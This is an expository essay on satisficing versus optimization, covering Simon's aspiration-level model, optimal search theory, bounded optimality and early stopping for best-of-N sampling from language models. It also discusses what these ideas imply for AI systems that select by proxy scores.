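# Satisficing and Optimization: Economic and Psychological Theories, and What They Imply for AI

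## What satisficing is, and four ways it might reduce to optimization

A person, a firm or a machine satisfices when it searches through options and takes the first one that is good enough. The aspiration level is the lowest value the chooser will accept. For example, someone who needs a second-hand car might buy the first one under $8,000 that passes an inspection. Comparing every car on sale within a hundred miles and buying the best would be optimizing, at least in the ordinary sense of the word.

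Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who moved into economics, psychology and computing, developed the idea in the 1950s as a rival to economists' account of choice. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) traced the problem to a field study he made in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together, and their heads kept quarrelling over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervision. The answer in Simon's economics books was to shift money between the two uses until an extra dollar did equal good in either. The managers couldn't do this because nobody could measure what a dollar spent on either use produced, and the two men disagreed about what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a grey city, and the other as a place where children played together with adult guidance.

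Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether satisficing really differs from optimization. The debate is hard to settle partly because "satisficing is really optimization" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Expected utility and the maximizer

A utility is a number that represents how much a chooser values an outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory has the chooser calculate each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If utility equals money, the bet is worth (−10 × ½) + (20 × ½) = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two in three, the bet is worth nothing. A maximizer is a chooser that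 takes the option with the highest expected utility.

The scale need not be there from the start. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that it follows from three conditions on preferences:

- Ordering: the chooser can compare any two options, and if it likes P at least as much as Q and Q at least as much as R, it likes P at least as much as R.
- Continuity: if Q lies between P and R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
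- Independence: if P is at least as good as Q, it stays so when the chooser mixes both, in the same proportion, with some third option.

Given these conditions, there is a utility function such that the chooser prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The theorem describes the pattern of preferences and does not require anyone to calculate expected utilities. Much of the later argument depends on this.

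### Simon's 1955 model

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) starts from much the same elements as the theory he wanted to replace. The chooser considers only some of the available alternatives. Each alternative a may lead to any of several outcomes, which make up the set S_a, and a payoff function V gives each outcome s a value. A maximizer that knows the probabilities P_a(s) picks the alternative with the largest sum Σ V(s)P_a(s). This requires a definite payoff for every outcome, a consistent ranking of all the payoffs, and the probabilities. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. He admitted that he had little evidence of his own against the theory. He drew on introspection and everyday observation, and claimed only that people often seem to use the shortcuts he described.

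The main shortcut is to reduce the payoff function to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A man selling his house might count any price of at least $15,000 as satisfactory. The chooser then picks a set of satisfactory outcomes and looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes all fall inside it. This rule is stricter than it looks. It ignores probabilities, so a single unsatisfactory outcome disqualifies an alternative however unlikely it is, provided the chooser has thought of it. In a draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) also listed a looser rule, which the published paper left out. Under that rule, the chooser accepts any alternative whose expected value reaches a threshold, so a large enough prize can make up for a small chance of ruin.

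The payoff function scores $16,000 and $25,000 both as 1, even though $25,000 is better. Simon had two replies to this objection. Offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller has to answer the $16,000 offer before he knows whether $25,000 is coming. Or the extra money may matter little to him, in which case a step is a fair approximation to a curve that flattens quickly. Neither reply helps with a seller who holds both offers at once and would like the other $9,000. But in Simon's example, the seller accepts the highest of the day's offers, as long as it meets his price. The aspiration level determines when he stops looking, and he can still take the better of two offers he already has.

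Simon used chess to illustrate how much work satisficing saves. Suppose White is about to make his twentieth move and has in mind some clearly won positions about ten moves ahead. He picks a move that seems to lead to one of them and goes through Black's replies. If a reply spoils the plan, he drops the move and tries another. If none does, he plays it without checking whether another move would also win. Eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 legal sequences, but when Simon worked through two middle-game positions this way, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in each. These are rough figures from one man and two positions. Simon's 1953 draft also describes the positions as "combinations", which in chess usually means forcing sequences, where the opponent has few sensible replies. The saving in a quiet position is therefore probably smaller, though it would have to be smaller by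 a very large factor to undermine the point.

If the chooser takes the first satisfactory option, the order of search matters. Two people with identical standards can choose different houses because they visited them in a different order. Someone selling a house doesn't set the order, since offers arrive when buyers make them. Simon conceded that no theory predicted which move a chess player would look at first, so the model could not predict which of several winning moves the player would make.

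There is also no guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. Simon's answer was that the aspiration level moves: it rises when the chooser finds good options easily and falls when he doesn't. A chooser who keeps lowering the bar will in the end find something that clears it. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of the literature since 1955, put the basic model into three steps:

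1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets or exceeds it, and take that option.
3. If no option has met it within a fixed period, change the level by a particular amount and return to step 2.

Choosers who find no satisfactory alternative can lower their standards or search more widely. Simon thought they differ in how they combine the two, with more persistent choosers widening their search before they lower their standards. In an appendix, he worked out the best acceptance price for a house seller who knows the probabilities of all future offers, but he expected real sellers to start with a high acceptance price and adjust it in response to the offers they receive.

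Simon's model also covers options that have several scores and no agreed way of combining them. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. A maximizer needs an exchange rate between these, such as how many dollars a year would make up for a given loss of sunshine. A satisficer can choose without one, by setting a separate aspiration level for each attribute and taking the first job that meets all of them. The payoff is then a list of numbers V_1, V_2 and so on, and an outcome is satisfactory when V_i ≥ k_i for every i, where k_i is the aspiration level for attribute i. Under this rule, a high salary can't make up for an unacceptable climate. The ordering condition of expected utility theory can fail here, because a chooser with no exchange rate may be unable to rank two jobs when each is better than the other on some attribute. The Milwaukee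 managers had this difficulty with playgrounds.

The 1955 paper does not name these ideas. According to Artinger and colleagues, Simon introduced the term "satisficing" a year later in a follow-up article in *Psychological Review*, where he described an organism with very limited mental powers that survives by a satisficing strategy well adapted to its surroundings. The broader term "bounded rationality" refers to rational behaviour within the limits of what a chooser knows and can compute. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, date its first appearance to 1957.

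### Four claims that satisficing is really optimization

People who hold that satisficing reduces to optimization may be making any of these claims:

- The representation claim: one can describe a satisficer's choices as maximizing some function.
- The cost claim: a satisficing rule maximizes value once one subtracts the costs of searching and deliberating.
- The process claim: the chooser actually computes a maximum when it decides.
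- The stability claim: a satisficer able to change itself or build other agents would produce a maximizer.

They differ even in a simple case. A tenant is looking for a flat. She scores flats from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Each viewing takes an afternoon, which she values at 2 points. She sets an aspiration level and takes the first flat that meets it.

The representation claim is almost trivially true of her. If we assign 1 to every flat that meets her level and 0 to every other flat, she always chooses a flat with a value of 1. The same approach works when she is unsure how a flat will turn out. Artinger and colleagues note that choosing the option most likely to reach the aspiration level is computationally equivalent to maximizing a function that steps from 0 to 1 at that level.

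The cost claim is harder to satisfy, because it depends on the level she sets. With a level of 50, she views two flats on average and gets one that scores 75 on average, for a net value of 75 − 4 = 71. With a level of 80, she views five and gets 90, which nets 80. With a level of 90, she views ten and gets 95, which nets 75. No other level nets more than a level of 80. A tenant who settles at 50 therefore still fits the representation claim, but the cost claim is false of her, because she nets nine points less than she could.

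Now suppose she does use 80, because an older friend told her never to take anything worse. The cost claim is true because her rule gives the best net value available, but the process claim is false because she hasn't calculated anything. The economist Milton Friedman defended models that treat people "as if" they maximized. In discussing this defence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that saying someone behaves as if she were a maximizer already concedes that she isn't one. For her neighbour, the process claim is true and the cost claim is false. He spends three weekends building a spreadsheet to find the ideal threshold for a one-month sublet, so he does compute a maximum, but he loses more by giving up those weekends than any flat could make up for.

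In a narrow form, the representation claim can fail where the cost claim holds. If the tenant's lease ends on the thirtieth, she may sensibly accept a flat in the last week that she turned down in the first. No function of flats alone fits both decisions, because she rejected and then accepted the same flat. Yet lowering her threshold over time may be the way to get the best net value. Letting the function depend on the date as well repairs the representation, but with enough repairs of this kind it will fit nearly anything and predict less.

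The stability claim concerns what happens when she delegates the search. Suppose she hires the first broker she can rely on to find her a flat scoring at least 80. A broker who ranks every flat in the city and picks the best one meets her requirement. If she talks to him first, a maximizer is now acting for her, although she never computed a maximum herself. If she first talks to her cousin, who stops at the first flat scoring at least 80, no maximizer is involved. Her rule is the same in both cases and gives her no reason to prefer the cousin.

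Simon allowed that a version of the cost claim might be true. In long-run equilibrium, he granted, choice with moving aspiration levels might even be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs counted. He did not think this undermined the process claim, because he cared about how a chooser could reach such choices with a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information, and he thought carrying out the full optimization was impossible.

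### Why a designer of AI systems would care

Optimization pressure is how strongly a selection process favours high scores compared with a random draw. A flat picked at random in the tenant's city scores 50 on average. The first flat at or above 80 scores 90 on average, and the best of a hundred scores about 99. Taking the first flat at or above 80 therefore applies more optimization pressure than picking at random, but less than taking the best of a hundred.

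A proxy is the score that an agent is selected by, or selects by, and it may differ from what people value. If the tenant has to score flats from the photographs in the listings, the quality of the photographs is a proxy for the quality of the flat. Among ordinary listings, better photographs mostly go with better flats, but the best set out of ten thousand may well owe more to a wide-angle lens and fresh paint over the damp. Selecting harder for a high proxy score can therefore lead to a worse choice.

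AI designers nearly always work with proxies: a test score, users' ratings, a short written goal. A system that stops at "good enough" looks attractive because it has less reason to search the extreme options where the score diverges from the designers' purpose. Partial satisficing is already routine in machine learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers who have many metrics and no sound way to combine them may optimize one and set aspiration levels for the rest. For example, they might require acceptable levels of false positives, coverage and running time from a classifier, but still maximize its accuracy.

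How much protection an aspiration level gives depends on which of the four claims is true of the system. The representation claim alone shouldn't worry the designer much, because a function that is flat above 80 gives a system no reason to push from 85 to 99. But when outcomes are uncertain, a system that maximizes its chance of reaching 80 can always try to raise that chance from 99 percent to 99.9.

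The cost claim is more troubling, because costs change. In the tenant's example, reducing the cost of a viewing from 2 points to 0.02 raises the best aspiration level from 80 to 98. Software can often generate and score one more candidate at almost no cost. If a system satisfices only because search is costly, and keeps its aspiration level matched to that cost, cheaper computing gradually turns it into something close to a maximizer, even though no one has changed its goal.

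If the process claim is true, the system already contains a calculation that ranks options and takes the top one, and the aspiration level is a setting on that calculation. A designer would then want to know what happens when the setting is wrong. The stability claim matters most for systems that write code, train other models or instruct other agents. The tenant's rule limited her own search but not the broker's. An AI system with the same rule could stop at "good enough" in all its own work but build agents that don't stop there.

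## The view that satisficing is optimization with search costs counted

On this view, stopping early can save more in search costs than it loses by missing a better option. To test this against someone's behaviour, we need to know which aspiration level would be best. Simon's 1955 paper contains a calculation of that kind.

### A house with a deadline

The calculation is in an appendix and concerns Simon's man selling his house. He sets a new acceptance price each day until he sells, and he wants the highest expected sale price.

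The seller's best acceptance price for any day is the amount he can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day and sets his later prices as well as possible. An offer below that amount is worth less to him than waiting. If there is a last day on which he will accept any offer, he can work out all his prices by starting from that day and going backwards.

Suppose one offer arrives each day, every amount between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller must sell within three days. On the third day he must take whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day he should accept anything above $15,000. Half of all offers exceed $15,000, and those average $17,500, so before he sees the second day's offer he can expect $16,250. On the first day he should therefore accept anything above $16,250. This policy gives him an expected sale price of $16,953, the highest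 any policy can achieve.

So the best policy here is a satisficing rule whose aspiration level falls over time. This seller could write down all three prices before the first offer arrived, because he learns nothing new from a low offer. He lowers his price because time is running out, whereas a real seller, as Simon describes him, lowers it because the offers disappoint him.

This model includes no search costs. Waiting hurts the seller only if he has a deadline, expects prices to fall, or values money less the later it comes. Otherwise he could hold out for ever higher offers, and there would be no best acceptance price. Simon also noted that finding the best acceptance price takes virtually complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers, while using an acceptance price only requires comparing it with each offer.

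### Putting a price on search

In *The Economics of Information*, the economist George Stigler (1961) treated search as costly. His data included the prices that 27 Chicago dealers asked for an identical Chevrolet in February 1959. The prices ranged from $2,350 to $2,515, with an average of $2,436 and a standard deviation of $42. A buyer who doesn't know which dealers are cheap can visit several and take the lowest quote. Each visit takes time, and each lowers the expected best price by less than the one before. The buyer should keep visiting dealers until the expected saving from another visit is less than its cost.

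If Chevrolet prices followed a normal distribution, Stigler's figures imply that a second quote saves about $24, a third $12, a fourth $8 and a fifth less than $6. A buyer who puts the cost of a visit at $7 should therefore get four quotes. A firm buying ten cars at once would save ten times as much per visit, so it should get more than ten quotes.

Stigler's buyer fixes the number of visits in advance and has no aspiration level, so he isn't satisficing yet. If the first dealer asks $2,350, the buyer still visits three more, although he has almost no chance of finding a lower price. It would be cheaper to decide after each quote whether to keep looking.

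McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, let the searcher do this. His worker receives job offers one at a time and accepts or rejects each. The simplest version of the model rests on these assumptions:

- The worker knows the distribution of offers, meaning how likely each value is.
- Every offer costs the same amount, c, to obtain.
- Offers are independent draws from the one distribution, so a bad offer doesn't make the next more or less likely to be bad.
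- The worker wants the highest expected value of the accepted job minus the total cost of search.

Let r be the net value she can expect from continuing to search optimally. Under these assumptions, r is the same after every rejection because she can't recover the money she has spent, the distribution hasn't changed, and she learned nothing from the last offer. She should therefore accept any offer worth at least r and reject the rest. This makes r her reservation value, the acceptance threshold that maximizes expected value minus search cost.

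To find r, consider what one more offer, X, does for her. She pays c, and then has the better of two things: the offer, or the value of searching on. Writing E for the expected value,

r = −c + E[max(X, r)].

Subtracting r from both sides and moving c across gives

c = E[max(X − r, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which another offer exceeds r, counting any offer below r as zero improvement. It falls as r rises, so each search cost corresponds to exactly one reservation value. At that value, the cost of one more offer equals the expected improvement.

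The result is a satisficing rule with an aspiration level that the worker never has to revise, because r doesn't change.

It also makes no difference whether she can go back to an offer she has turned down, because any such offer was below r. The economist Mark Dean, in *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1*, reached the same equation for a chooser with a limited set of options, all of which stay available. He worked backwards from the last unexamined option and found that the threshold was the same however many options were left. If no option meets the threshold, the chooser ends up with the best one. The house seller's price, by contrast, fell because his offers lapsed and he had to take the last one.

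McCall also used the model to explain why some people don't look for work. If a person values her income and leisure without a job more than r, she has no reason to start searching. In his view this describes "discouraged workers", who face high search costs and poor offers. Lower search costs would raise r and bring some of them back into the market.

### Cheaper search and higher standards

The equation is easy to solve when every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that a draw beats r is then 1 − r, and the draws that do beat it do so by (1 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives c = (1 − r)²/2, and so

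r = 1 − √(2c)

for any cost up to one half. The average number of draws is one divided by the chance of success, or 1/(1 − r).

| Cost per draw | Reservation value | Average number of draws | Average value accepted | Average total search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The first row is the tenant's search for a flat, with her 100 points rescaled to 1. Her best aspiration level and average net value were both 80 points. The two are always equal at the best threshold, because r is defined as the value of the search.

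Each time the search cost falls by a factor of 100, the gap between the threshold and the maximum shrinks by a factor of ten, and the number of draws grows by a factor of ten. A chooser who accepts only the top fifth of options at one cost accepts only the top 0.2 percent when the cost is 10,000 times lower. The threshold stays below 1 as long as search has any cost.

As search costs fall, the threshold moves towards the distribution's highest value, or keeps rising if there is no highest value. For an exponential distribution with an average of 1, where most options are modest and a few are very good, the threshold r is the natural logarithm of 1/c. The three costs in the table give thresholds of about 3.9, 8.5 and 13.1. The average number of draws rises from 50 to 5,000 to 500,000, so in the last case the chooser rejects almost every option.

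An observer can check the claim because it implies that a searcher's level depends on the cost of a draw. Someone who keeps her level at 0.8 after that cost falls to 0.0002 nets about 0.9 when she could net 0.98, so the claim is false of her. An optimizing searcher's level should also rise when the best options become better or more common, and stay the same when the set of options merely gets larger. Experimenters have tested such predictions in the laboratory.

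How well a searcher does also depends on whether she has the right distribution in mind. McCall showed that a worker who overestimates her prospects searches too long and one who underestimates them stops too soon. The two errors can differ in cost. Suppose job offers are worth between $100,000 and $200,000 over the life of the job, with every value equally likely, and each offer costs $2,000 to obtain. The best threshold for accepting an offer is $180,000, which is also the expected net gain from using it. A worker who thinks the whole range is $10,000 higher holds out for $190,000. She expects to need five offers, but needs ten on average and nets an average of $175,000. One who thinks the range is $10,000 lower settles for $170,000 and nets an average of about $178,300. One who thinks it is $20,000 higher holds out for $200,000 and, if she never revises her opinion, almost never takes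 a job.

McCall outlined a version of the job search model in which the worker starts with a probability distribution over the possible wage distributions and updates it by Bayes' rule after each offer. She still follows a threshold policy, but recalculates the threshold each time. After poor offers, she infers that the market is worse than she thought, which generally lowers her threshold, while good offers raise it. This brings the theory much closer to Simon's description of sellers, whose aspirations follow their experience. The calculation is harder, however, and McCall pointed to a worked method only for one simple family of distributions.

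### Options that differ from one another

So far, every draw has come from the same distribution and had the same cost. Real options often differ in both, so the chooser must also decide where to look first. Weitzman (1979) modeled this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* as a set of closed boxes. Each box i holds an unknown reward X_i from its own known distribution and costs c_i to open. Pandora, the searcher, may open boxes in any order, stop at any time, and keep the best reward she has found.

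In principle she could work out the value of every possible situation and reason backwards. This quickly becomes unmanageable, since 20 boxes can be open or closed in over a million combinations. Weitzman proved that she doesn't need to. She can give each box its own reservation value z_i, using the same equation as before:

c_i = E[max(X_i − z_i, 0)].

She then opens the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops as soon as her best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. Each box's reservation value is calculated without using any information about the other boxes.

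The best order of search can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha takes one period to develop and omega takes two, with interest at 10 percent a period. Alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The firm should still develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer, and saves more on average. Starting with omega gives an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. With the delays included, omega's reservation value is about 58, compared with about 56 for alpha.

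The reason is that a large prize ends the search. If omega succeeds, the firm never has to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still there. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives a similar example in which a searcher who opens the safer box first would go on to open the risky one whatever she found, so starting with the safer box can't save her anything. A box's reservation value depends only on the upper part of its distribution, so if outcomes already below that value become worse, the box keeps its place in the order.

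Weitzman's rule answers part of Simon's objection that the full calculation is beyond any real chooser. The problem has a hopelessly large set of contingencies, but the optimal policy takes only one number per option. The rule also gives another reason for aspiration levels to fall during a search. Pandora opens her most promising boxes first, so the reward that would make her stop gets lower as she goes on.

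But Weitzman warned that this shortcut doesn't readily generalize. He listed many features of real search that his model leaves out, including what one box reveals about another, opening several at once, aversion to risk, and offers that lapse. *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of preparing for later stages of a search. An oil company drills in stages that each yield 100 with a probability of one half and cost 10 to inspect. If it has already paid for access to the last stage, it should continue unless it has found at least 80. If access would cost another 10, that threshold drops to 60. With 70 in hand, a company that has paid for access should therefore continue, while one that hasn't should stop, even if both have drilled the same wells with the same results. A single reservation value per stage can't account for this difference, because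 the right threshold depends on what the company has already paid for.

### Deliberation without probabilities

The economist Charles Manski dropped the assumption that the chooser knows the distribution. *When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) sets out his theory, which was published the same year. The chooser knows only that every payoff lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. Expected value is then undefined, so Manski has the chooser minimize maximum regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best payoff available and the payoff the chooser ends up with after subtracting the cost of deliberation. The chooser works out the largest regret each strategy could lead to and picks the strategy for which it is smallest.

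He has three strategies. He can take an arbitrary option without thinking, at no cost. He can optimize, learning which option is best at cost K. Or he can satisfice, setting an aspiration level and learning, at cost k, whether any option reaches it. He may do this several times with different levels. Satisficing here differs from examining options one by one until one is good enough, because each check gives a yes or no answer about the whole set.

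The best aspiration level in each round is the midpoint of the range still open. With payoffs between 0 and 100, the first level is 50. If some option reaches it, the next level is 75, and if none does, the next is 25. Each round halves the range whether or not an option reaches the level, while any other level would leave more than half in the worse case. The chooser should add another round as long as it cuts his largest possible regret by more than it costs. The number of rounds is therefore the whole-number part of log₂((U − L)/k), where U and L are the upper and lower limits of the payoffs and k is the cost of a round.

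With k at 5, this gives four rounds. They cost 20 and leave a range of 6.25, so the largest possible regret is 26.25. A fifth round would cost 5 and reduce the range by only about 3. The chooser should therefore optimize if finding the best option outright costs less than 26.25, and satisfice if it costs more. Thinking about the choice is not worthwhile when k is above 50 and K is above 100.

Manski's chooser raises his standard after good news and lowers it after bad news, as Simon's does, and needs far less information than McCall's, so the model is a strong reply to the complaint that optimizers must know too much. It also changes the claim, because the strategy protects the chooser against the worst case rather than maximizing expected value minus costs. There is no expected value to maximize, and someone with even a rough idea of which payoffs are common could often do better on average.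 The chooser must also know both costs and work out which strategy to follow. The theory leaves out the cost of working out the strategy, which invites the objection that counting it starts an infinite regress.

### Leaving the optimizing to a designer or to evolution

Someone has to solve these problems, but it needn't be the chooser, as in the case of the tenant who took her level of 80 from a friend. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave this idea a precise form, which they called bounded optimality. They began with a particular machine, with limited speed and memory, and all the programs it can run. Each program has an expected performance in the environments where the machine will work. Slowness lowers a program's performance because the environment changes while the program computes. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected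 performance.

Here the designer maximizes over programs, and can finish before switching the machine on. The best program may be a simple threshold rule. Suppose the house seller leaves the sale to a device that can store only one price, which it must use on both the first and second days before taking any offer on the third. The best price to store is about $15,774, which gives an expected sale price of $16,925. A device that could store a separate price for each day would use $16,250 on the first and $15,000 on the second, and its expected sale price would be $16,953, or $28 more. The simpler device only compares each offer with a number, but it is bounded-optimal for what it can store.

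In 2020, the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths used the same idea to build a method for studying the mind, called resource-rational analysis. The researcher first states the problem that a mental process solves. She then assumes a set of operations that the brain can carry out and a cost for each, and derives the procedure that best balances expected utility against cost. If people behave differently, she revises her assumptions about the operations or their costs and tries again. On this account, evolution, childhood development and learning shape the procedure, so people don't need to know why their shortcuts work, or even that they have any.

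In this form, the cost claim can hold even though the process claim fails. It also avoids one of Simon's objections. Simon agreed that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence in search if payoffs and the cost of finding alternatives were measurable in the same units, but he objected that "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs". Evolution can favour organisms that get equally good results at lower cost even if the organisms don't know those costs. Simon suggested in a footnote that one might judge an organism by the survival value of its choice mechanism.

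However, selection favours the better of the variants that exist, and these may all be far from the best rule the organism's brain could run. A rule's survival therefore shows that it beat its rivals, but not that it is optimal once search costs are counted.

The other difficulty is that costs are hard to observe. In the uniform case, every threshold between 0 and 1 is optimal for some cost. The tenant who settled for a flat at 50 seemed to be losing nine points because she valued an afternoon at 2, but 50 would be optimal if she valued it at 12.5. An economist who infers her costs from her behaviour can always conclude that she optimized, and then the cost claim is as empty as the representation claim. The cost claim is informative about her only if there is separate evidence of what her afternoons are worth, or if the same cost also predicts what she does when the flats change. Resource-rational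 analysis faces this risk whenever researchers adjust the assumed costs after seeing the data.

### When to stop sampling a language model

Software engineers have an easier time because they can set the search cost themselves. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a common way to improve its output, known as best-of-N, is to generate N answers, score each with a reward model, and return the one with the highest score. The reward model is a second model, trained on comparisons between answers to predict which are better. With N fixed at 32, the program generates 32 answers even if the third was excellent, so it is inefficient in the same way as Stigler's car buyer.

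BEACON, a method by Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, decides after each answer whether to generate another. It treats the reward scores as independent draws from a normal distribution whose average and spread are unknown, as in McCall's version with learning. The steps are these:

1. Generate three answers, score them, and estimate the average and spread of the scores.
2. Look up the expected gain from continuing, given how far the best score so far lies above the average and how many draws remain.
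3. If the gain is no greater than the cost of an answer, stop and return the best one. Otherwise generate another, update the estimates and go back to step 2.

The program uses the estimated spread as its unit for both the gain and the cost. It stops early when the answers score much alike, because another is unlikely to be much better, and keeps going when they vary widely. An extremely low score would inflate the estimated spread and prolong the search needlessly, so the program replaces such scores with the average when it updates.

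Wan and colleagues compared BEACON with best-of-32 on three sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy over the three sets for one of the two reward models they used.

| Language model | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy with best-of-32 | Accuracy with BEACON | Average answers generated by BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
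| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

BEACON kept most of the benefit of 32 answers with between a sixth and a half of the sampling. It lost about a percentage point of accuracy or less here, and up to 2.5 points in win rate on a test of general instruction-following. Simpler rules that stop when the answers agree used even fewer answers. On Qwen2.5-7B they needed fewer than five but got only about 49 percent of the problems right. BEACON has to generate its answers largely one after another, so a user may wait longer than for 32 answers produced at the same time.

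BEACON's claim to optimality covers only the reward score minus the sampling cost, and holds only if scores are normally distributed. Whether a high-scoring answer is correct depends on the reward model. The engineer sets the cost to trade quality against computation, so the program's standard for "good enough" is optimal only relative to that setting. If the cost were close to zero, BEACON would almost always generate all 32 answers and return the one with the highest score, as best-of-32 does.

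## The view that satisficing is a different way of deciding

Critics of the cost claim agree that search is costly, but they doubt that people set their aspiration levels by weighing those costs, or that levels reached in other ways generally match the ones the calculation would give. *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut, 2007) repeats a "hallway syllogism" that the political scientist Jonathan Bendor wrote down but disagreed with. According to the syllogism, bounded rationality amounts to satisficing, and satisficing is simply a theory of search that counts the costs of computation, so bounded rationality is a minor change to the theory of optimal search. The arguments below are mostly about the second premise.

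### What the chooser has to know

Simon had objected that his house seller would need "virtually complete information" about future offers to calculate the best price. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, made the same point about the cost of search. To stop at the optimal moment, a chooser must estimate the cost and benefit of searching further, in a situation that is already too complicated for him to optimize, whereas a satisficer can stop without that estimate.

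In another lecture of the same year, *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, Simon (1978) seemed to retreat from part of this view. Simon wrote that the same marginal principle determines how much optimizers and satisficers invest in search, with each continuing until the cost of a little more search equals the improvement expected from it. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a satisficer who never estimates marginal cost can't match it to marginal benefit. He may have meant only that both hold out for more when offers are good. They still respond differently to cost. If viewings get cheaper and the flats stay the same, an optimizing tenant raises the minimum she will accept, but a satisficer whose minimum follows the offers has no reason to.

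A defender of the cost claim can answer that a rough guess is usually good enough. The tenant's best level was 80, which netted her 80 points, but any level from 70 to 87 nets her more than 78. If she believed that each afternoon of searching took 4.5 points off her net score, or only 0.85, when it really took off 2, she would still lose less than two points by acting on her mistake. Mistakes about the flats can do her much more harm. If no flat in the city scores above 75, a tenant who holds out for 80 will search for ever. Simon's satisficer avoids this by lowering his level after a fixed period, and he doesn't need to know why he has found nothing. McCall's searcher, who learns by Bayes' rule, avoids it too, but she has to begin with a list of the distributions she might be facing.

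Some optimal rules need very little information. Artinger and colleagues discuss the secretary problem, which the statisticians John Gilbert and Frederick Mosteller analysed in 1966. Options arrive one at a time in random order, the chooser can't go back to one she has passed over, and she can only rank those she has seen. To maximise her chance of getting the best option, she should let the first 37 percent go by and then take the first one that beats them all. This is a satisficing rule that takes its aspiration level from a sample and requires no knowledge of how values are distributed.

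However, the chooser must know how many options there are, and she must have the odd goal of getting the best option and counting even the second-best as a failure. Even then, she gets the best option only about 37 percent of the time. In 1999, the psychologists Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller studied other goals, such as getting the highest value on average, and found that they call for looking at fewer options before being ready to pick one. So the chooser has to know which search problem she has before she can use the optimal rule.

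The economist Sidney Winter had raised this difficulty in 1964, in a passage that Callebaut quotes. To treat satisficing as optimal search, Winter wrote, is "merely to push the crucial problem back a stage". Somebody still has to learn the probabilities, recognize what kind of search the situation calls for, and work out the procedure, all with the limited resources that made the original choice hard.

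### The cost of deciding how to decide

Economists have long treated information as costly, but most of their models treat thinking as free. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, argued that this is inconsistent, since gathering information and thinking both use up scarce resources. Adding the cost of thinking to a model creates a new problem that is also costly to solve.

Suppose a driver has parcels for 11 addresses and wants the quickest round trip from her depot. There are almost 20 million possible routes. Conlisk writes P for the original problem and F for the operation of adding the cost of deliberation to a problem. The regress then runs as follows:

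1. P: which route is quickest? This treats planning as free.
2. F(P): how long should she plan, given that planning takes time?
3. F²(P): how long should she spend working out how long to plan?
4. F³(P) and so on: each problem includes the cost that the one before it left out, and has a cost of its own that it leaves out.

In Conlisk's notation, a decision X has payoff Π(X). Deliberation effort T costs C per unit and produces a decision X(T), which tends to come closer to the best one as T grows. Problem P is to choose X to maximize Π(X). Problem F(P) is to choose T to maximize E{Π[X(T)]} − CT, the expected payoff minus the cost of deliberation.

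Suppose that after T minutes of planning, the driver's route takes 64/(T + 1) minutes longer than the quickest one. With no planning, she loses 64 minutes. With T minutes of planning, she loses a total of T + 64/(T + 1) minutes. This total is smallest when T is 7. She then plans for seven minutes and drives eight minutes longer than the quickest route takes, so she loses 15 minutes. In 1964, the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called this kind of choice an "optimally imperfect decision".

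But the driver can find the seven minutes only if she knows the formula. If working it out takes her ten minutes, she loses 25 minutes that day. A colleague who always plans for five minutes, because five is a round number, loses 15.7 minutes.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, saw this problem in 1954 and suspected that treating calculation as an act to be decided on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". The economist Leif Johansen concluded in 1977 that at some point one has to decide by intuition. Conlisk found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail, by Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser (1988), Holly Smith (1991) and Barton Lipman (1991). In his view, the regress seems to block any attempt to make optimization the ultimate basis of all behaviour. The chain has to end somewhere in something else, such as learning or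 adaptation.

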